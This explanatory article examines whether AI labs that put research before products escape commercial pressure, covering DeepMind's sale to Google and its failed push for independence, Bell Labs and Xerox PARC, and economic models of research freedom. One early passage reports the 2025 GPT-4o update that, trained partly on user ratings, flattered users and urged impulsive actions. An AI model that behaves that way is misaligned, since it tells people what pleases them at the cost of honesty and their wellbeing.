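# AI labs that put research before products, and whether this shields them from commercial demand

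## What it means to insulate an AI lab from commercial demand

Most large artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories sell products, and the need to sell them affects which research they do. A few have tried to avoid this influence. DeepMind, a London laboratory, relied for years on funding from Google, which bought it in 2014. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company that the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two partners started in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Isomorphic Labs, a separate company spun out of DeepMind, applies DeepMind's protein research to drug design, and its customers are pharmaceutical companies.

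A research-first lab chooses to make research its main activity and to treat products as secondary or leave them for later. A lab may be product-light, meaning it has few or no products on sale, only because it is young and has not finished one yet.

Commercial demand means what paying customers want an AI system to do well, and what a company thinks its next product must do well to win them. Insulation is any arrangement of money or control that lets a lab choose research without first considering what customers will pay for. It matters because it may affect a lab's capability priorities, the skills it chooses to develop first, which can be seen in its projects, its staff and how it divides its computing power. If customers mostly want fluent chat and working code, a lab that depends on them may put off work they aren't asking for, including some that might make AI safer or matter more in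 the long run.

### How sales affect research

Commercial demand can influence a lab's models most directly through training. After a large language model (LLM) has learned to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, developers refine it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers call these scores reward signals. A company with hundreds of millions of users can readily get them from its users' judgments of the answers.

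OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which this insulation failed. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and among other changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released it and began to withdraw it four days later. The fault was more in the model's manner than its ability, and the company corrected it quickly. Still, OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged flattery, and the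 company gave users' approval more weight when it decided to release the update.

Serving customers also takes computing power. Running a deployed model to answer users, which the industry calls inference, occupies specialised chips that a lab could otherwise use for experiments. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was roughly half research and training and half inference, with a larger research share in 2024. Press reports that Epoch AI compiled put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research computing (with the cost spread over several years) and $1.8 billion for inference, a little under a third of the total.

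A share of computing capacity can shrink while the amount grows. On Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Half of that is more than three times two-thirds of the previous year's capacity. Revenue helps pay for such growth, but much of it goes to inference computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent about $4 billion on inference alone.

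Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a company with a product must also employ many engineers and salespeople and devote much of its research to product features. He argued that after those expenses, much richer rivals have a far smaller advantage in research money over SSI, which had raised $3 billion. He has an interest in making that argument. Patel answered that by public estimates companies like OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that such companies spread the money over many lines of work, which may be true but does not remove the gap in spending.

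Managers then decide which projects get chips and staff. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report, ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. According to people close to the company, those who worked on anything other than language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas properly. The teams behind the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora felt neglected.

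OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account. He said long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's compute and investment, and that releasing models to users speeds up the science by providing feedback. The claim about compute is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's even split for 2025, unless Chen counted the training of new commercial models as foundational or left inference out of the total. His point about feedback is stronger, because a lab without users has fewer ways to find out that an idea fails.

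Managers can neglect technologies that their customers don't yet want without being careless or short-sighted. In *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, Christensen and Bower (1996) studied the makers of computer disk drives. The established firms led in every sort of new technology, even radical ones, as long as existing customers had a use for it. The same firms failed to develop simpler technologies that at first suited only small new markets. Inside each firm, money and enthusiasm went to projects for powerful customers, and projects without customers languished. On this account, commercial demand changes the direction of research but need not slow it, so a lab could lead the world in coding ability while neglecting something that nobody yet buys.

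### Money and decision rights

Insulating an AI lab from commercial demand requires money that does not depend on customers and decision rights that a funder cannot override. Decision rights are the legal or practical power to choose projects, approve releases and set budgets. A funder can overrule a lab that has only the money. DeepMind, for example, had Google's funding but tried and failed to win legal independence. A founder who controls every vote in a company with no money has only the decision rights.

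Some decision rights are easier to take away than others. An executive's promise to leave the researchers alone can work well for years, but it may not last after the executive retires or changes their mind. A contract or a majority of the voting shares is harder to undo. Even then, whoever sets next year's budget can influence the choice of projects without vetoing any, so control of the budget is probably the most important right.

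Experience in other industries suggests that money alone achieves little. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) reviewed what happened when established firms faced new technologies that did not suit their existing business. Executives who saw the technology as a threat put resources into it, but other kinds of inertia still kept their firms from adopting it. Leading firms could hold their position by setting up autonomous units, separate from the parent company. One newspaper that kept its lead in the move from print to digital had run its digital venture as a separate organisation from the start. The parallel with AI labs is imperfect, since these units were free to pursue different customers, while a research-first lab wants to postpone customers altogether.

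### Who pays, and what they can ask for

The terms of funding can matter as much as the amount, and some of the best evidence for this comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American non-profit organisation, with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Hughes institute appoints people for five years, typically renews them at least once, and lets them change direction when an idea fails. Scientists whom it drops keep their funding for two more years while they look for other support. The standard NIH grant pays for one project with defined deliverables, typically for three years, and renewal is not very forgiving of failure. The Hughes scientists produced 39% more papers than the comparison group, and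 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also produced 35% more papers that were cited less than the least-cited work they had published before their appointment, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

*Philanthropy* of this kind asks for neither profit nor shares. A charity can insist on its mission and decline to renew a grant. Charities' main weakness as funders of AI is that they have too little money. The Hughes institute was committing almost $700 million a year when Azoulay and colleagues wrote, while OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

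A rich parent company can pay on something closer to that scale. In return it can ask for help with its own products, and it can also merge the lab with another department or use the chips elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents of computing at the end of 2025. The range reflects uncertainty about how Google divides its chips between the lab, outside cloud customers and other AI applications. A lab with no customers of its own can therefore have to compete for chips with departments that have many. The parent may also pay the lab for services. The lab then books intra-group revenue, meaning money from other companies with the same owner, which looks like sales in the accounts although no outside customer has bought anything.

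*Venture capital* funds buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them later at a large profit. They can accept years without income as long as they expect the shares to rise in value. They usually want a seat on the board, but their strongest hold over a lab is that they can refuse to join the next round of funding. A high valuation also puts pressure on a lab. The Irish Times describes OpenAI as having to prove to investors that it will earn enough to justify a valuation of $500 billion.

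A lab with no sales has little to show investors except its results and its staff, so departures can make it harder to raise money. Staff left Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, to return to OpenAI. One former OpenAI researcher suggested to Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had seen a chance to damage the start-up's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing members of a founding team leave. This is one person's guess about a rival's motives, but the risk to fundraising is real, and having no customers does not reduce it.

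A founder can fund a lab from another business without any outsider's approval, at least if the founder owns that business outright. The lab then depends on one person's wealth and continued interest, and the founder may eventually want to use the lab's models in the other business.

*Contracts in one scientific field* are the closest to ordinary sales. A drug company might pay a lab to work on a disease the company chooses, with further payments as results arrive. The lab doesn't have to serve the mass market, but a few buyers choose many of its problems. Such a contract is more like an NIH grant, which has defined deliverables, than a Hughes appointment.

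### Illustration: a lab with $3 billion

Take an imaginary lab that raises $3 billion, sells nothing and spends $1 billion a year. Its runway, the time until the money is gone, is three years:

runway = money in hand ÷ (yearly spending − yearly income) = 3 ÷ (1 − 0) = 3 years

The lab must find new money within three years, whatever its founders intend. They must start looking sooner, because negotiations take months and a lab that is nearly out of cash bargains badly, so they probably need something persuasive to show after about two years.

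How long the money lasts depends heavily on these assumptions. If spending tripled in the second year, the money would last about 20 months. OpenAI's computing budget is due to roughly triple between 2025 and 2026, on Epoch AI's figures. If the lab sold a product and cleared $500 million a year from it, the money would last six years, but customers would then be covering half of the budget and the founders would have to think about keeping them. A budget of $1 billion a year is also modest for a leading lab. The whole $3 billion would have paid for about six months of OpenAI's reported computing in 2024, and would pay for about three weeks of its planned computing in 2026.

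### Comparing one lab with another

To judge any attempt at insulation, it helps to ask how long the protection lasted, what ended or weakened it, and what the lab worked on that comparable labs did not.

A lab can lose its funding and its control over projects at different times, so dating the end of its protection takes some care. A parent company may keep funding a lab generously for years after it starts choosing the lab's projects. The causes can also overlap, since a funder may lose patience, a rival's success may alarm everyone at once, or the founders may change their minds. Sutskever told Patel that SSI might change its plan partly because he sees value in powerful AI being out in the world, and no investor needs to force such a change.

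It is much harder to establish how insulation affected the research itself. Founders who seek protection may already have unusual research tastes, and might have pursued them anywhere. Their staff select themselves too. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied biologists who held several job offers at once and found that firms that let their scientists publish paid about 25% less on average. The discount appeared only when comparing offers made to the same person, presumably because the ablest candidates attract both better pay and more freedom. The paper also explains why open science might raise wages: it can give a firm earlier access to useful discoveries, and the firm can share the gains with its staff. The lower pay suggests that a taste for research freedom outweighed this effect. If AI researchers resemble Stern's biologists, a research-first lab fills up with people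 who already wanted to do that kind of research.

Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate commercial motives from scientific ones. Tworek, who had led the company's work on models that reason, left in January 2026 to pursue "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", in particular continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it knew. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had refused his requests for more staff and computing power. Others said that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with his specific approach and thought the existing language-model architecture more promising. The refusal may have been commercial, scientific or both. If a lab without customers hired Tworek to work on continual learning, an outsider could not easily tell whether the lab's freedom had produced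 the research or had only given him a place to do work he already wanted to do.

Azoulay and colleagues faced the same difficulty, since the Hughes institute does not pick its scientists at random. They built a comparison group from winners of early-career prizes, weighted it to resemble the Hughes scientists, and compared each person's work before and after the appointment. They still had to consider whether more resources, higher status, better colleagues or better trainees explained the results. No such sample exists for AI labs, since only a handful are insulated and several of those have no record from before their funding. Some also had a great deal of money as well as freedom, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Changes within a single lab are probably more informative. If the terms of funding change while most of the researchers stay, a shift in projects is some evidence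 that the terms mattered. But the whole field may have shifted in the same years, and ruling that out requires a similar lab whose terms stayed the same.

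## Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the economics of protected research

Companies sheltered research from customer demand long before AI labs tried to. The two best-known American examples, Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, depended on parent companies whose profits were largely protected from competition, and both companies later lost that protection. Economists have since proposed reasons why a company might give its scientists freedom and why it tends to take it back.

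### Two corporate laboratories

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly, set up Bell Labs in 1925 with its equipment maker, Western Electric. AT&T's local telephone companies paid it a share of their revenue, and part of this money went to research. Regulators generally let the companies recover this fee through telephone charges, so subscribers paid for the research through their bills. Western Electric paid for developing new equipment.

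Bell Labs staff invented the transistor in 1947, and other companies made much of the money from it. Under a 1956 antitrust settlement, AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of most businesses other than telephones. AT&T could accept this because the companies that used its discoveries did not compete with it for telephone customers. Bell Labs scientists did not have to ask what subscribers would buy, but they worked closely with the practical problems of AT&T's network. Tsao (2025), in *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future*, argues that labs of this kind excelled because practical problems inspired fundamental discoveries.

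Another antitrust case ended the arrangement. In January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies and lost their fees. It kept most of Bell Labs but had to fund research from businesses that faced competition, and over the following years it moved much of the work closer to its products. Good science continued for a while. In 1986 Arthur Ashkin and his colleagues there built the first optical tweezers, which hold tiny objects in place with light, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business and most of the labs as Lucent, which cut research heavily after its sales collapsed at the end of the telecoms boom. Quartz reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos all want to recreate Bell Labs, but none of them has a telephone monopoly to fund it.

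Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970 and paid for it with profits from photocopiers, which its patents had protected from competition. In 1975 Xerox settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license those patents, and American and Japanese rivals took much of the market. By the time of the settlement, PARC's researchers had built a laser printer, the Ethernet office network and the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen.

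Xerox earned a great deal from the laser printer, which was close enough to a copier for its engineers and sales staff to understand. It did much worse with the computer. It didn't launch the Star, a commercial successor to the Alto, until 1981. Each machine cost more than $16,000, and an office needed several to get much benefit. IBM brought out its far cheaper Personal Computer the same year. Apple and Microsoft reaped the rewards of the graphical interface (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015, *Killing the Golden Goose?*).

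Research is difficult to manage because scientists are more productive when they have creative freedom, which often means separating them from the rest of the business, but a separated lab can drift away from what the company needs. Companies also tend to invest in projects close to what they already do. The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that a firm with a broad range of technologies is more likely to find a use for its researchers' discoveries. Xerox was mainly a copier company, and most of PARC's best ideas were in other areas.

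### When freedom pays and when direction pays

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models the choice between a university, where scientists choose their own projects, and a firm, where the owner has the right to choose them. A research-first lab falls somewhere in between, though the model's "university" can represent any lab whose funder cannot overrule its scientists.

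A line of research has k stages, all of which must succeed before anyone can sell a product worth V. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative strategy, which may be more interesting but does not advance the line. The scientist prefers the practical strategy with probability α. Nobody knows the scientist's preference beforehand, because it depends on details that emerge only when the scientist starts work on the idea.

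A scientist could earn R in another job. Having to follow the less attractive strategy is as unpleasant as losing an amount z. A university leaves the choice to the scientist and pays wₐ = R. A firm always orders the practical strategy, so it must pay more to make up for the times when the scientist would have preferred something else:

wₚ = R + (1 − α)z

At the last stage the firm expects to gain pV − wₚ, and the university αpV − wₐ. The firm gets more work on the practical strategy but pays higher wages. Subtracting one expression from the other shows that the firm does better if (1 − α)pV > (1 − α)z, which simplifies to:

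pV > z

For an earlier stage i, the prize is the value of reaching the next stage, Πᵢ₊₁, under whichever arrangement is better from there on. The firm then does better at stage i, and at every later one, if:

pΠᵢ₊₁ > z

Each stage further from the product adds another chance of failure and another wage to pay, which lowers Πᵢ₊₁, the value of reaching the next stage. It is therefore better to give researchers freedom early in a line of research and direct them near the end. This order never reverses, even if some stages are much harder than others.

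The numbers below are invented, except the wages, which match an example in the paper's introduction. A research line has five stages and a final value V of $10 million. Each stage succeeds half the time if the scientist follows the practical strategy (p = 0.5), and scientists prefer that strategy 80% of the time (α = 0.8). The outside wage R is $100,000 and z is $500,000, so a firm must pay $200,000. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

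| Stage | Value of succeeding | p × that value | Firm's expected gain | University's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (last) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,800 | 3,900 |
| 4 | 4,800 | 2,400 | 2,200 | 1,820 |
| 3 | 2,200 | 1,100 | 900 | 780 |
| 2 | 900 | 450 | 250 | 260 |
| 1 | 260 | 130 | −70 | 4 |

The firm does better wherever the third column exceeds 500, which is in the last three stages, so the university should do the first two. A firm that owned the whole line would expect to lose money at the first stage, so it would never begin. The result depends on the size of the prize, V. If V were $100 million, direction would pay from the first stage onwards.

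Aghion and colleagues use an example to show how a firm can lower the chance of success by taking over a line of research too soon. The line has eight stages, and the employer can hire several scientists for each. Under the best arrangement, the university does the first three stages, and the line succeeds 7.8% of the time. If a firm takes over as soon as it can make any profit, after one stage, the chance of success drops to 4.4%. At the wages it has to pay, the firm hires only about two scientists for the second stage. However, the example sets the university's wages at zero, which exaggerates the difference.

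Freedom is worth more if the alternative strategy sometimes opens up new lines of research. The condition then becomes pΠᵢ₊₁ > z + pᵣγΠₒ*, where pᵣ is the chance of a breakthrough, γ is the number of new lines it opens, and Πₒ* is the value of each line if it starts in a university. A firm ignores the extra term because the new lines are too far from a product to be profitable at its wages. As suggestive evidence, the paper cites a study of 49 venture-backed companies, only one of which changed its core business between its first business plan and three years after going public.

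Real firms do grant some freedom. At the time, 3M and Google apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on research they chose. In an extension of the model, an owner has to spend effort to learn enough to direct the scientists. That effort is worth more when the next stage is more valuable, so a firm that mostly leaves its scientists alone at first will interfere more as their work gets closer to a product. It cannot credibly promise otherwise, because it agrees on wages before it decides how closely to supervise. University administrators have little reason to interfere because they have no share in the profits.

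How much this matters depends on how much pay scientists will give up for freedom. Aghion and colleagues use the wage difference from Stern's study of biologists but argue that it understates the value of freedom, because Stern could only observe people who were considering jobs with and without that freedom. Some scientists might refuse to work under direction at any wage.

### Why a funder might tolerate failure

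A funder that leaves scientists free to choose their work can still influence them by what it rewards. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this with an employee who works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. A familiar method succeeds with a known probability. A new method is less likely to work at first, but if it does, the employee learns that it is probably better than the familiar one.

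Suppose the familiar method works half the time, while the new one works 45% of the time on the first attempt and, if that succeeds, 70% of the time on the second. Using the familiar method twice produces one success on average. Trying the new method first, then repeating it if it succeeds or returning to the familiar one if it fails, produces 0.45 + (0.45 × 0.7) + (0.55 × 0.5) = 1.04, so the experiment is worthwhile even though it will probably fail.

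The employer cannot see which method the employee is using. A bonus for early success would encourage the employee to use the familiar method, which is more likely to work the first time. The best contract for encouraging exploration therefore pays nothing extra for early success and a large bonus for later success. It pays someone who fails and then succeeds more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is risky enough, the contract may even reward early failure, because an early failure is then better evidence that the employee tried something new than two successes would be.

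The employer also has to commit in advance. A series of short contracts works as well as a long one for routine work, but short contracts always cost more when the aim is exploration, and in some cases cannot induce it at all. A lab that has to raise money every two or three years is in much the same position as an employee on short contracts. The threat of dismissal can either help or hinder exploration, because it discourages both idleness and experiment, so Manso does not conclude that a funder should never close a failing lab.

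Some evidence supports the theory. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, by Ederer and Manso, tested it in a laboratory and found that people explored more when their pay scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success. Tian and Wang, whom Manso cites, found that companies were significantly more innovative when their venture capitalists tolerated failure.

Azoulay, Manso and colleagues came closest to testing Manso's model on working scientists when they studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The institute's long, forgiving appointments resemble the contracts the model recommends for exploration, and its scientists published far more highly cited papers than comparable scientists on ordinary government grants. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and adds that the institute funds a narrow elite and that Azoulay is unsure how well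 its approach would scale. The doubt about scaling matters less for a single AI lab, which can also choose from a small elite, than for a proposal to fund a whole field this way.

### Why American companies cut back on science

The troubles of Bell Labs and PARC were part of a wider change, in which American companies kept spending on research and development (R&D) but devoted less of it to science. Arora and colleagues matched about 312,000 scientific articles to 1,014 listed American companies, each with at least one patent. Among those that reported R&D spending, the share publishing at least one article a year fell from 18% in 1980 to about 5% in 2007. The share taking out patents rose from 15% to just under 25%, and R&D spending stayed at around 3% of sales.

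Greater secrecy probably doesn't explain the fall in company publications, which was steepest in journals of basic research, where papers give away less of commercial value than in applied ones. Buyers also paid a smaller premium for the scientific publications of the companies they acquired, while the premium for patents held up. The published version, *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), reached similar conclusions for 1980 to 2006. Patents went on citing science at the same rate, so it had not become less useful.

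The 2015 draft linked the decline to competition from Chinese imports and to companies' narrower range of businesses. It found no sign that companies were having more trouble keeping the benefits of their research to themselves, and noted that patent and copyright law had become stronger. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) gave more weight to rivals' use of companies' research. It used 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it, and less when their rivals' inventions did. According to a 2020 draft of the article, citations in rivals' patents had grown faster than citations in companies' own. These citations are more direct evidence that research benefits rivals than the state of patent law is. The findings also help to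 explain why AT&T could be generous with its discoveries before 1984, when it had few rivals that could benefit from them.

### What this implies for AI labs

Applied to AI, the model of Aghion and colleagues suggests that a lab will lose its freedom when its research starts to look valuable. While a product seems remote, an owner gives up little by leaving researchers alone. If a competitor shows that people will pay for the technology, V rises, fewer stages remain, and the owner has more to gain from choosing the projects. The work on spillovers suggests that the lab will also publish less once rivals can use its papers. A funder with a binding long-term commitment might leave researchers free for longer, but a company's owner can usually change its mind.

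The analogy is weakest on costs. The model counts only the pay of scientists and their supervisors, and AI researchers also need a great deal of computing power. Suppose that each scientist uses computing worth C at every stage, whoever the employer is. Since both sides pay it, C drops out of the comparison, and the firm still does better when pΠᵢ₊₁ > z. But the research now has to earn back C as well. In the original model a university can afford an early stage that a firm cannot if αz > R. With computing included, the requirement is:

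αz > R + C

In the illustration above, αz is $400,000 and R is $100,000, so freedom makes additional research affordable only if computing costs less than $300,000 per scientist at each stage. OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research computing in 2024, which would be $1 million each if a thousand researchers shared it. At that cost, any stage early enough for freedom to work better than direction would lose money whether scientists were free or directed. Lower wages would not save enough to cover the computing, so the research would need a patron with motives other than profit. Aghion and colleagues include such a patron in their model, a government agency that funds some lines of research whether or not they are worth the money.

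The requirement could still hold for some people. A leading researcher who would give up millions of dollars rather than work on someone else's project has a very high z, and a lab may be able to hire that person only by offering freedom. But expensive computing raises the cost of each failure, which also weakens the case for tolerating failure.

Another difference is that research in the model earns no income until the last stage. Patients can't use a half-finished drug, but a language model that falls far short of its makers' ambitions can still attract paying customers. An AI lab can therefore face commercial demand at almost any point in its research, and its owners have a reason to direct the work much earlier than the model implies.

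In AI, universities are also poorly placed to do the early-stage research that the model assigns to them. MIT Sloan describes research by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson showing that industry is taking the lead in basic AI research and that academics are being priced out. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues similarly found, in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, that American companies began doing research in the 1920s, when the country's universities were behind the world's best. If AI companies do basic research partly because universities can't afford to, they have a reason to keep some of it going even when no customer is asking for it.

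## DeepMind's sale to Google and its failed bid for independence, 2010–2021

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, which gave them funding that did not depend on customers. They spent much of the next seven years trying unsuccessfully to win decision rights as well.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Hassabis, who had designed video games and earned a doctorate in neuroscience, was chief executive until August 2026, when he became chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The company had a ten-year plan to build an AI with the thinking power of a rodent, but nothing to sell. In a 2024 documentary, Hassabis recalled investors asking what his product was, a question he found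 prosaic. Peter Thiel's venture firm invested more than $2 million in early 2011. Elon Musk invested about $8 million in 2013 and has said he wanted to keep an eye on progress in AI.

### Why the founders sold

DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) put its loss for 2013 at £6.6 million and its cash at the end of that year at £32.0 million. That was enough for almost five years at the same rate of spending, but the founders wanted to grow much faster. In 2014, its first year under Google, the company's expenses were £38.2 million, according to DeepMind's *Audited Financial Statements*. At that rate, the £32.0 million would have lasted about ten months. To grow as quickly without a parent company, Hassabis would have had to return to investors almost at once, and they would have asked about the product again.

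Several people familiar with the decision said that the founders feared losing their independence but thought Google's money would give them time to concentrate on science. Hassabis said much the same in the documentary, describing the deal as a chance to stay in London, avoid products and "do pure research". He also had a financial interest, as he owned 21% of DeepMind. Google has never disclosed the price, but three people put it at around $650 million.

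Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Facebook's offer would have made the founders richer, but Hassabis doubted that Mark Zuckerberg cared more about AI than about other new technologies. Larry Page, who then ran Google, had been interested in AI for much longer. Google was also willing to accept an ethics board, which Facebook reportedly was not. Hassabis has had many years to polish this explanation, and founders who turn down money usually prefer to give a principled reason. Still, he did accept the smaller offer, which came with conditions.

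The deal's reliance on Page's enthusiasm was also a weakness. He handed the daily running of Google to Sundar Pichai in 2015 and stepped down as chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, at the end of 2019. Any informal agreements between Page and DeepMind's founders then depended on Pichai.

### What Google agreed to

Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the sale agreement. The founders reportedly obtained four conditions: DeepMind would stay in London, it would choose its own research, an ethics board would oversee its technology, and Google would not put that technology to military use. The evidence that these conditions were in writing is stronger for some than for others.

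*1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, reported in 2019 that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale went through. The agreement reportedly gave an ethics board control over any AGI that DeepMind built. If the report is right, the founders had a contract, but it would apply only once somebody decided that a system counted as AGI. Until then, it gave the board no say over projects or budgets.

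The evidence for the military condition is a 2015 interview in which Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy that the founders and Google had agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work. He was in a position to know, but the public still can't tell how the promise was worded or who could enforce it. The only evidence for conditions on the London base and the freedom to choose research is the founders' description of how things worked. DeepMind stayed in London and for years mostly chose its own research, but Google could have allowed both without any contract.

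The ethics board did very little. DeepMind declined to say who sat on it, and it reportedly met only once, in 2015, with Musk attending. Later that year Musk helped found OpenAI, partly because he distrusted DeepMind. Most people who knew enough about AI to supervise the lab had their own plans for the technology, which made independent members hard to find.

The public filings are clearer about who gained formal control. DeepMind's accounts for 2014 record that all three founders and the investors' representatives resigned as directors on 24 January 2014. New directors took over the same day. Under British law, a company's directors are responsible for running it, and its shareholders can replace them.

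DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) states that by 2022 the company had a single share, that Alphabet controlled the company through a holding company, and that other Alphabet companies employed all its staff. The directors delegated everyday decisions to the managers, who reported on some of them to Alphabet's board. Hassabis could choose the research because Google let him. If Google had changed its mind, he would have had no shareholder vote to oppose it with, though he could have resigned or tried to persuade his colleagues to leave with him.

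### The plans for a separate company

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new holding company, Alphabet, and became one of several businesses it owned. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become another, so that it would answer to Alphabet rather than to Google. Google's self-driving car project soon made this move and became Waymo.

Alphabet's executives, including Ruth Porat, then the finance chief, refused DeepMind the same treatment, according to three people familiar with the discussions. They argued that AI was too strategic to let go, and that Waymo could expect many customers while DeepMind had only one, Google. DeepMind's founders had sold to Google so that they would not need customers, and the executives were now using the lack of other customers as a reason to keep them inside the company.

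The founders turned to other designs. Mallaby describes a proposed board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the two companies disagreed, either would have needed at least two of the independents to win a vote, so whoever appointed the independents would have had considerable influence. Such a board could have stopped Google from redirecting the lab's research but could not have made Google keep paying for it, so DeepMind would also have needed another source of money.

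Another of the founders' ideas was a "global interest company", a category that does not exist in British law. The name resembles that of the community interest company, a form Britain introduced in 2005 for businesses that must use their assets for public benefit. A global interest company would have had to rely on its own constitution and contracts to get a similar effect across many countries.

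The Wall Street Journal first reported the failed negotiations in May 2021. According to the Journal passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders had also sought a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021) lists a partial spinout among the options in the Journal's story.

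The founders therefore wanted to decide who would control AGI if they succeeded, as well as to be free from Google's product demands. Google would have had to give up what might become its most valuable asset. It might have been more likely to accept a narrower request, such as a guaranteed research budget for ten years, because it would have given up less. But that would not have given the founders control of the technology, which seems to have mattered most to them.

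DeepMind's founders also looked for outside money. According to Mallaby, they planned to raise $5 billion, including $1 billion from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. That would have been a large part of Hoffman's fortune. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, Hassabis and other leaders told employees that they intended to break away from Google. That year Google sent back the founders' proposal with its own changes. The talks went on for almost four more years without an agreement.

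### An attempt to make money from trading

DeepMind also explored financial trading, which could have paid for research without any customers in the usual sense. In December 2015 a team from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, met Hassabis and other executives in London to discuss using AI to trade. One person who knew about the meeting said that Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme and that talk of markets sounded grubby after that. The two sides still sketched out a project called DeepTick.

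DeepMind later decided to do the work alone, with more than 20 researchers and engineers. Former employees said the system sometimes beat the market in simulations, but that financial markets proved hard even for AI. Hassabis was more interested in other things, and the project faded. Google declined to comment on it and said its teams constantly evaluate projects.

Most of this comes from anonymous sources. The project's manager partly corroborated it on his public LinkedIn profile, where he wrote that he had worked on a product for investment management. No one has reported that DeepMind traded with real money, and in its financial accounts the company attributes its revenue to work for other Alphabet companies. The project did not fund DeepMind's independence.

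Even a successful fund would have had to be very large. Suppose that DeepMind had managed other people's money and kept 20% of the profits, a traditional charge for a hedge fund. To cover its 2017 expenses of £334 million, it would have needed profits of about £1.7 billion. At a return of 10% a year, that means managing about £17 billion:

money under management = 334 ÷ (0.20 × 0.10) = £16,700 million

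By 2021 DeepMind's expenses were nearly four times as high. Trading would have freed the lab from having to please consumers, but trading enough to cover those expenses would probably have taken up many of its best people, and clients would have expected steady returns.

### Revenue from a single customer

DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company at the centre of the lab, must file annual accounts. It had no revenue in 2015. In 2016 it began charging other Alphabet companies for its work and received £40 million, according to DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2017). Amounts in the table are in millions of pounds, and the operating result is revenue minus expenses, before interest and tax.

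| Year | Revenue | Intra-group revenue | Expenses | Operating profit or loss | Staff costs | Revenue as a share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 40 | 164 | −124 | just over 100 | 24% |
| 2017 | 54 | 54 | 334 | −280 | 200 | 16% |
| 2018 | 103 | 103 | 568 | −465 | 398 | 18% |
| 2019 | 266 | 266 | 717 | −451 | 467 | 37% |
| 2020 | 826 | 826 | 780 | +46 | 473 | 106% |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,365 | 1,254 | +111 | 969 | 109% |
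| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,081 | 1,010 | +71 | 595 | 107% |

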